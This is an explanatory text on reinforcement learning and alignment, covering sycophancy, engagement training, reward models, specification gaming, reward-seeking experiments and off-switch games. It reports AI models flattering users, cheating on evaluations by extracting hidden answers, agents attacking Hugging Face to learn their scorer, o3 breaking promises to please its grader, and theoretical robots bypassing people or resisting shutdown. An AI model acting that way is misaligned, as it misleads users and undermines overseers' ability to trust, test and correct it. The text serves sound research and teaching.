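A later study in *Science* by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues found that eleven leading AI systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, according to WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026). The researchers also observed about 2,400 people discussing personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who talked to an over-affirming chatbot became more convinced that they were right. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) adds that they were less inclined to apologize, yet trusted and preferred the agreeable chatbot. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* reports that participants rated agreeable and other chatbots as equally objective, so they could not easily correct for the flattery.

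The same answers therefore changed people's judgment and made them like the chatbot more. Training a chatbot on these reactions would reward it for influencing people, although this experiment did not include such training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how training on imperfect human feedback can favor agreement over accuracy.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger specifically for engagement. Seven of eight new models released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests on real users, with gains of up to 8.8% in what the paper calls breadth and 19.4% in depth. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. The team found data on users' behavior too noisy for that role. Predictions of whether users would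 continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up were in the end used only to select training examples.

These tests show that a company can raise engagement over repeated rounds of training, but not whether the users were better served or had changed. A one-week test also couldn't distinguish the two policies in the ten-day example, because they are tied after seven days.

None of these studies followed the whole process in real people, from training a system on their reactions to a lasting change in their tastes that then raised the system's reward. The evidence is strongest for the separate steps.

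### Influence that people want

A ban on all influence would prevent these harms, but it would also rule out teaching. Suppose the ten-day example is about a child who can play games or practice the piano. The child gives games 0.6 a day and practice 0.2 for three days, then comes to enjoy practice and gives it 0.9. Many parents would welcome this change, even though the numbers are the same as before.

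Carroll and colleagues make this point with an AI personal trainer. Its user, Diana, is tired and doesn't want the trainer to urge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad it did. This example has the same rewards and transitions as the one about Bob and the conspiracy theories, so a standard based only on them can't allow the trainer and forbid the conspiracy theories. The designer needs more information, such as whether the system deceived the person or whether the person had asked for help to change. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate changes in their own preferences directly.

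ParetoUD allows some teaching. If the child wants to learn from the start and rates practice at 0.7, practice scores higher than games under both the child's original preferences and the later ones, so the standard permits lessons. A child who starts at 0.2 would get none. The standard protects people from unwanted pressure, but it also rules out help they would later be grateful for.

User ratings can also be a poor guide to good teaching. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more. A reward based on enjoyment would favor the chatbot that agreed.

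Some researchers propose limiting influence instead of banning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes methods that treat a person's values as a fixed target, and cites Kanwal and Tran's proposal that the central task of alignment should be regulating AI's influence on preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) sets separate limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and in total. It measures these shifts against how the preferences would have developed under a baseline policy.

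In the ten-day example, the user's rating of provocative items jumps by 0.7. A limit of 0.1 a day would spread that change over a week, giving the user time to notice it, and a limit on the total could stop it partway. The same limits would slow down the piano lessons. "Constructive Alignment" expresses most concern about large or rapid shifts that leave people worse off, but deciding whether someone is worse off still requires choosing which version of that person to ask.

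The baseline can also be hard to establish. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological list of tweets from the accounts each user followed. But people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so over time the chronological list partly reflects the ranking's influence.

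## Language models trained by reward

Developers train language models with rewards from several sources, including user ratings, networks that imitate human judgments, and programs that check answers. All of these methods treat writing text as a decision problem.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one of them. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this process as an MDP:

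| Part of the MDP | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State | the prompt and all the tokens written so far |
| Action | the next token |
| Transition | the new token joins the end of the text, with certainty |
| Reward | 0 until the answer ends, then a score for the whole answer |
| Policy | the language model |

The state has to be the whole text so far. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a model continuing "the quick brown" with "fox" cannot rely on the last token, "brown", alone. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore gives $10^{2500}$ possible states for texts of 500 tokens, compared with about $10^{170}$ legal positions in Go.

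This MDP has no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a correct answer that took 23,000 tokens would earn about a ten-billionth of its reward.

### Reward models and automatic checks

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, divides the recent history of this training into three overlapping phases.

| Phase | Source of the reward | Typical length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, 2022–2023 | a learned reward model | about 500 tokens |
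| Reasoning, 2023–2025 | an automatic check of the answer | 500 to over 30,000 tokens |
| Agents, since 2024 | success or failure at a whole task | 10 to over 100 turns, often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens |

A reward model is a network that gives each answer a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$ is

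$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time.

An automatic check computes the reward without a learned reward model. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs tests on a program, and usually returns 1 or 0.

The basic training method then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ after each answer:

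$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes the chosen token more likely. $R$ is the reward for the answer, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. If two of eight answers are correct, the baseline is 0.25. The update makes every token in the correct answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the wrong answers less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

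When an agent gets a single reward for the result of a run, that reward applies to every token, including those that had nothing to do with the result. Zhang calls the task of working out which actions deserve the reward "credit assignment", and it gets harder as runs get longer. If an agent fails because of one wrong move in its third turn, its correct actions get the same penalty as the mistake. Developers can add rewards for intermediate steps, but this is reward shaping, which can change the optimal policy, as happened with some of the driving rewards.

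### What changes when the model uses tools

Developers originally designed these methods for single answers, as *Agent-R1* (2025) notes. A language-model agent can also search the web, run programs and edit files over many turns. The text so far then no longer settles what happens next, because the result of a command also depends on files and servers that the model may not have seen. *AgentRL* (2025) therefore splits the state into two parts,

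$$s_t = (s_t^{\text{env}},\, s_t^{\text{ctx}}),$$

where the first is the state of the environment and the second is the text in front of the model. Since the model sees only the text, the problem is a POMDP.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a text adventure game as an example. The agent writes "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, but it can't see the rest of the game's world. The action is the whole command, because the game responds only to complete commands.

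An agent can also influence what it will see. *ProgAgent* (2026) compares two ways of calling tools. In one, the raw output of every call goes into the model's text. In the other, the model writes a program that calls the tools and prints only selected results. This keeps the text short, but the model doesn't see anything the program doesn't print.

The standard solution to a POMDP is to act on a belief state. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, interprets a language model as an approximation to Bayes' rule that turns documents, emails and tool outputs into probabilities. These probabilities can be misleading if the list of possible states is poor. Dixon tested an investment agent that kept assigning a high probability to a state labeled "crisis", although markets turned out fairly calm. He suggests that the label had come to cover several different kinds of uncertainty.

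Hidden states also make it harder to learn from records of past runs. Suppose an agent repairs databases that come in an old and a new version, equally common, and its logs don't record the version. It installs an update on every new database and skips the update on every old one, and all the repairs succeed. There are at least two possible explanations:

- Installing the update always works, but skipping it works only on old databases. On average, the update raises the chance of success by 0.5.
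- Skipping the update always works, but installing it works only on new databases. On average, the update lowers the chance of success by 0.5.

The logs would be identical in both cases. Zhang proves a general version of this result, so no method can always determine from text logs, actions and rewards alone whether an action helped. The remedy is to restore the environment to the same state and try both actions, but this is often impossible with a live website.

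### The optimal policy with a penalty for change

A model trained only to maximize its reward can drift far from the language it started with. Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is normally the same model before this training. Both *Collab* (2025) and *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) start from a problem of this kind. For a given prompt $x$, the quantity to maximize is

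$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ scales the penalty.

The optimal policy has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

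$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, so it is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. $J$ is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

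Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the first with reward 0 and the second with reward 1. The reference model gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so the odds of the second answer are 1 to 9. The optimal policy multiplies these odds by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
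| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the optimal policy here has to randomize, because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as the state and action. The scale of the rewards also matters, since doubling them all has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. An answer with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward.

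The same policy can also be built up token by token. The value of an unfinished text $s$ is

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{V(s_a)/\beta},$$

where $s_a$ is the text after adding token $a$, and the value of a finished answer is its reward. This is the Bellman equation with a softer operation in place of the maximum. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the value of the best continuation, and for very large $\beta$ it approaches the reference model's average.

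In the example, suppose the reference model begins with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "Yes", in 20% of cases it reaches the answer that earns a reward of 1, and after "No" it never does. At $\beta = 0.5$, "Yes" has a value of 0.41 and "No" has a value of 0. The optimal policy begins with "Yes" 69% of the time, and after "Yes" it reaches the rewarded answer 65% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives the 0.45 in the table.

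### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

The formula treats the reward as correct, but a reward is a measurement and can be wrong. When training optimizes a reward model's score too strongly, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues on this effect.

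Adding a third answer to the example shows how this can happen. The answer is worthless, and the reference model gives it only one time in a million, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 2.

| β | Share of the good answer | Share of the worthless answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.00003 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
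| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |

At first, reducing the penalty raises both the score and the quality. Below a certain penalty, the policy shifts to the worthless answer, and quality collapses while the score approaches its maximum. A developer who saw only the score would think training was going well.

A larger penalty can also have side effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compared training runs of Olmo 32b, an open model, without the penalty ($\beta = 0$) and with it ($\beta = 0.02$), in a setting that allowed reward hacking. With the penalty, the model's written reasoning was more often unfaithful, meaning that it did not reflect how the model had reached its answer.

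Automatic checks avoid the errors of a reward model but make others. In the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, a model changes the code of real software projects, and hidden tests decide whether it succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated review with a final human judgment found 200 broken tasks, and a review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

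Some tests reject correct programs because they check for details that are not in the instructions. Others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete program passes. The engineers found inadequate coverage in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the automated review found it in 4.1%.

Leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on these tasks in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be correct work that happened to satisfy a bad test, but no one can tell how many from the score alone. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

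The audit concerns a test of finished models, but developers also use such tests as rewards. Suppose a program earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If correct programs fail 20% of the time and incorrect ones pass 10% of the time, their average rewards are 0.8 and 0.1. Random errors like these slow learning, but correct programs still earn more. Errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous. A shortcut that always passes earns 1 every time, so without a penalty the optimal policy is to always take it.

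### Cheating and the measured ability of GPT-5.6 Sol

Current models find such shortcuts. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts.

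| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's standard method counts them as failures, but a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

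According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and most often said they did so to learn how their scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Does a trained policy pursue reward?

An optimal policy maximizes reward by definition, but it doesn't follow that a trained network has reward as its goal. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner (under the pen name TurnTrout), makes this argument and says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In the update rule above, the reward $R$ only determines how much the parameters change. The network need not receive $R$ as an input, and the finished model runs without it.

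In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, three policies earn the same reward: running right, looking for the coin and doing whatever earns reward. The training signal can't distinguish them, so something else has to determine which one the network learns.

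The other side expects strong training to favor the third policy. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one participant argues that a simple learning rule can produce a network that itself works like a reward maximizer. Imagine a machine with two levers, one of which pays out half the time while the other never does. The levers occasionally swap places. A network trained on this machine might learn to change levers after five failures in a row. If the chance that the levers had swapped just before the failures began was 1 in 20, Bayes' rule gives odds of

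$$\frac{1}{19}\times 2^5 \approx 1.7$$

that they swapped, or a probability of 63%. After four failures the probability is only 46%. The learned habit therefore matches the calculation of an agent that models the machine and maximizes its reward, although the learning rule contains no such calculation.

Højmark and colleagues also argue that more training on more environments should favor attention to the grader (the process that scores a policy's answers), particularly in models that know they are in training. A policy that works out what the grader will reward can do well in many environments, while a habit like running right works in only a few.

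In his original essay, TurnTrout argued that a network has no concept of reward early in training, so pursuing reward was unlikely to become its main goal. Language models, however, have already learned about reward from text before reward-based training begins. In a 2025 follow-up, he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

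The follow-up also separates two meanings of "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. In reward optimization, a model tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by altering the function that calculates the reward. TurnTrout argues that nearly all known cases are specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to alter its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

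### An experiment with opposite beliefs

TurnTrout noted that nobody had good data on a subtler possibility, that a model might leave the reward function alone but choose actions because they earn reward. Identical behavior can have different causes, and even a model that writes about getting a high reward may only mean doing the task well. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed an experiment to address this problem.

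They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set claims, for example, that the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, while the other set reverses the two. If the copies then write different code, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. The measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$. In the first term the grader $G$ favors $f$ and the other party $D$ opposes it, and in the second they have changed places. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader.

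The conflict between the two parties is essential because a helpful model might adopt the grader's style, on the assumption that users would like it too, if the documents described only the grader. Højmark and colleagues encountered this problem in early trials. They then tested the improved method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

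They used the method to study what happens when a model learns to hack its rewards. The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to reward-hack shifted by 86 points. They also applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader's preference more, but there was little or no trend in conflicts between other parties.

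Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
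| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Their effect shows that its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because every document mentioned honesty. The gap between the columns is therefore more informative than either number alone.

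Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the models' written reasoning instead. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, they report that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training continued. In a simpler setting, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* found that a model increasingly followed hints about the reward rather than direct instructions as this kind of training went on.

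These results support the claim that reward training can make a model act on its estimate of what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. This goes beyond specification gaming, because the same model behaves differently when only the information about the grader changes. But the results don't show that reward is the model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also includes a model that satisfies the grader's criteria to protect some other goal.

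The results also do not refute TurnTrout's prediction. He would count it as wrong only if a model tried to influence the reward signal and also usually chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the promise test, the model could earn the reward by completing the task, so it did not have to choose between them.

The evidence is also limited to the settings tested, mainly coding. Højmark and colleagues don't claim that their measure describes a model's behavior in every setting, and they can't rule out that some other difference between the documents affected the results. Some models also recognized similar tests as tests and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators wanted.

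### What a capable policy reveals about its environment

A policy can also contain information about how its environment works, even if nobody built a transition model into it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this must be so for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
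- The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input.
- For every goal with up to $n$ successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

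$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof relies on observing which of two incompatible goals the agent pursues. For example, suppose the battery robot works on a high battery 100 times, recharging as needed in between, and must choose whether to aim for the battery running low at most 40 times or more than 40 times. A capable robot picks the second goal, because the battery has a 0.5 chance of running low each time. If the limit is 60 instead, it picks the first. An observer can therefore infer the probability from the limit at which the robot's choice changes.

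For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is 0.105 when $n = 51$ and 0.053 when $n = 201$. If $\delta$ is instead 0.9, the maximum error is 0.1 when $n = 501$, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals.

A generally capable agent can still have a poor model of rare events. If $P = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, the error can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability.

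The theorem also requires goals with more than one part. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is more likely to succeed, but not how likely success is.

In their experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the assumption about success. The other assumptions are harder to reconcile with a language-model agent on the internet, which sees only part of an environment that keeps changing. The theorem also uses "world model" in a narrow sense, to mean information that can be recovered from the policy. The agent need not have a separate component that predicts what will happen, or use one to plan.

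The theorem also does not establish what a trained policy pursues, because it takes the agent's goals as given. Richens and colleagues contrast their method, which infers a model of the environment from the agent's policy and goals, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the agent's goal from its policy and a model of the environment.

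## A robot with an off switch, unknown rewards and overridden actions

In a standard MDP, the designer gives the agent its reward function, and every action the agent chooses takes place. Both assumptions are questionable when a robot has an off switch. A person who presses the switch presumably disagrees with the robot about how good its action is, and pressing it replaces that action with another.

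In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both players' payoff from the action is its value $U$ to the person. Only the person knows $U$.

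Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the better of the two is

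$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\},$$

which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. The advantage is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result.

In an ordinary MDP, an agent that is uncertain about its reward can plan using the expected reward, as long as it cannot learn more about the reward. For example, if the battery robot's rescue penalty were 5 or 15 with equal probability, the robot could plan as if it were 10. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn more, because the person's decision reveals whether $U$ is positive. If the switch instead turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot should act.

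*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the off-switch problem as a game of incomplete information, in which nature draws $U$ and only the person sees it. For the robot, $U$ is a hidden part of the state, as in a POMDP, but here another player can see it.

### People who make mistakes

If the person errs with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth

$$0.6\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 10 - 0.4\,\varepsilon\times 10 = 6 - 10\varepsilon,$$

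so it beats acting only while $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4. More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, and suppose it is at least 0.5. Acting is then worth $20p-10$ and waiting $10p-10\varepsilon$, so waiting is better when $\varepsilon < 1-p$. In other words, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to make a mistake than the robot would be by acting.

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting for a perfect judge and loses $10\varepsilon$ by waiting for a fallible one. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

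In the paper's own model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person lets an action worth $U$ go ahead with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. At $\beta = 24.7$, the person misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 40% of the time, but one worth +100 or −100 only 1.7% of the time.

Designers could make robots wait more often by making them extremely uncertain, but the robots would then propose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version in which the robot first gets a noisy hint about the person's preference. The payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the quality of the hint. A robot that is too uncertain disregards useful hints, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

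### Assistance games

The general proposal behind the off-switch game is to build agents that maximize a reward they don't know and must learn about from people. Researchers call the resulting decision problems assistance games. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, argued for this approach in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes a simple repeated assistance game. In each round, the person has a preference $\theta$ and takes an action $a_H$. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds with an action $a_A$. Both then receive the reward $r(a_H, a_A; \theta)$. The assistant's policy is a rule for responding to the person's actions, so its success depends on how clearly those actions reveal what the person wants.

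*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what an assistant can infer. Suppose a cook who wants soup has to start by fetching a pot, while a cook who wants pasta can equally well start with the pot or the sauce. The assistant initially considers both meals equally likely, then sees the cook fetch the pot. Soup cooks always do this and pasta cooks do it half the time, so the probability of soup rises only to $1/(1+0.5)$, or 2/3, even if the cook is perfectly rational.

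The cook can help by choosing actions that show which dish they are making. If cooks always start with the sauce when making pasta, and the assistant expects this, it can infer that a cook who starts with the pot is making soup. The paper proposes a solution in which the person teaches in this way and the assistant interprets the person's actions accordingly.

The shutdown problem also fits this framework. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the person's message contains both a shutdown command and preferences. These preferences may be incomplete, like the taxi managers' ranking. The robot's possible responses include deferring to the person and blocking its own shutdown.

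### A wrong prior

The case for waiting depends on the robot's probabilities being right. Suppose a programming error makes the robot assign a probability of 0.99 to a good result when the true figure is 0.6, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates a value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it acts. The true values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for waiting, so it should have waited.

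Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a more damaging case, using another name for assistance games (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). A safe action is always worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the person knows. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates +54 instead of −50. Such a robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because 2 and 54 are both better than 1. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average payoff is

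$$0.45\times 2 + 0.45\times 1 + 0.05\times 2 - 0.05\times 50 = -1.05.$$

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better. It can learn the person's preference perfectly and still ignore the command, because the error is in how it converts that preference into a reward.

Carey then considered a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown commands. The person can order the safe action and then shutdown. Working robots take the safe action and earn 1, while faulty ones take the risky path but must shut down before doing harm. The average reward is 0.9. However, a faulty robot will bypass the state where the command works if it can reach its goal another way.

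Changing the reward for shutdown is also unreliable. If the reward is large, robots that work properly shut down too and achieve nothing. If it exactly matches the reward the robot expects from continuing, the robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the button would slightly lower its expected reward, but avoids the button when doing so would raise that reward even slightly.

A defender of assistance games can reply that the designer should have included the possibility of such errors in the prior. Carey answers that the robot would then need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a system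 is feasible within the framework but does not provide one.

More evidence can't correct a prior that leaves out the truth. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. People's protests could at most change its estimate of the color. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent that modifies itself could end up in this position. If it discards concepts such as consent because they seem irrelevant to its reward, it treats later corrections about consent as noise. The paper presents its classification of such failures as theoretical, not as a description of deployed systems.

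### People who know less than the robot

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a robot helps a person delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the robot knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

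| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. The best she can do is approve it on version 2.0 and reject it on version 1.0, for an average of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The optimal robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. Although the person is perfectly rational and both players want the same result, the robot bypasses her half the time.

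If the robot could tell her the code type, it could always wait, and she would approve only the two compatible combinations, for an average of 2. If she could tell the robot the version, the robot could decide alone and also average 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a player who knows everything relevant that the other knows can make the decision alone without loss.

Between these extremes, giving the person better information can make the robot wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always waits if the person sees only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, the robot's best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Limited communication can have the same effect. In some games, adding one message to the robot's vocabulary changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

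One reply is that these robots bypass people only when doing so benefits those people. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff may leave out some of what people want, in which case it is risky to give up human control to maximize it. They also say they don't know how often such situations arise in practice.

All these results assume that asking does not reduce the reward. Garber and colleagues cite 2022 work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original theorem needs this assumption. In the first example, waiting is better than acting only if asking reduces the reward by less than 4.

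### When the robot has learned enough

As the robot learns what the person wants, its reason to wait disappears. If the probability of a good result rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the highest human error rate at which the robot would still wait falls from 40% to 1%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection to Russell's group, calling it "fully updated deference".

The robot may also be able to learn $U$ without leaving its switch on. If it disables the switch, finds out $U$ from another source and acts only if the action is good, this plan is worth 6, while waiting for a fallible person is worth $6-10\varepsilon$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since the person's decision is the only source of information in their game.

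Defenders can reply that a robot that has learned the right reward will do what the person wants, so switching it off would usually be a mistake. People's preferences can also change, which gives the robot a continuing reason to consult them. But the first reply depends on the robot having learned correctly. If its prior is wrong, more evidence can make it confident in the wrong reward, and that is when people most need the switch. The objection is therefore much stronger combined with Carey's than alone.

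*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives an agent a reason to obey that doesn't depend on uncertainty. It criticizes the assumption that an agent is indifferent between resisting shutdown and allowing it if everything afterwards is the same. Once the history includes a person's request to shut down, the two cases differ because the agent respected the request in only one. An agent that cares about human preferences would care about this difference.

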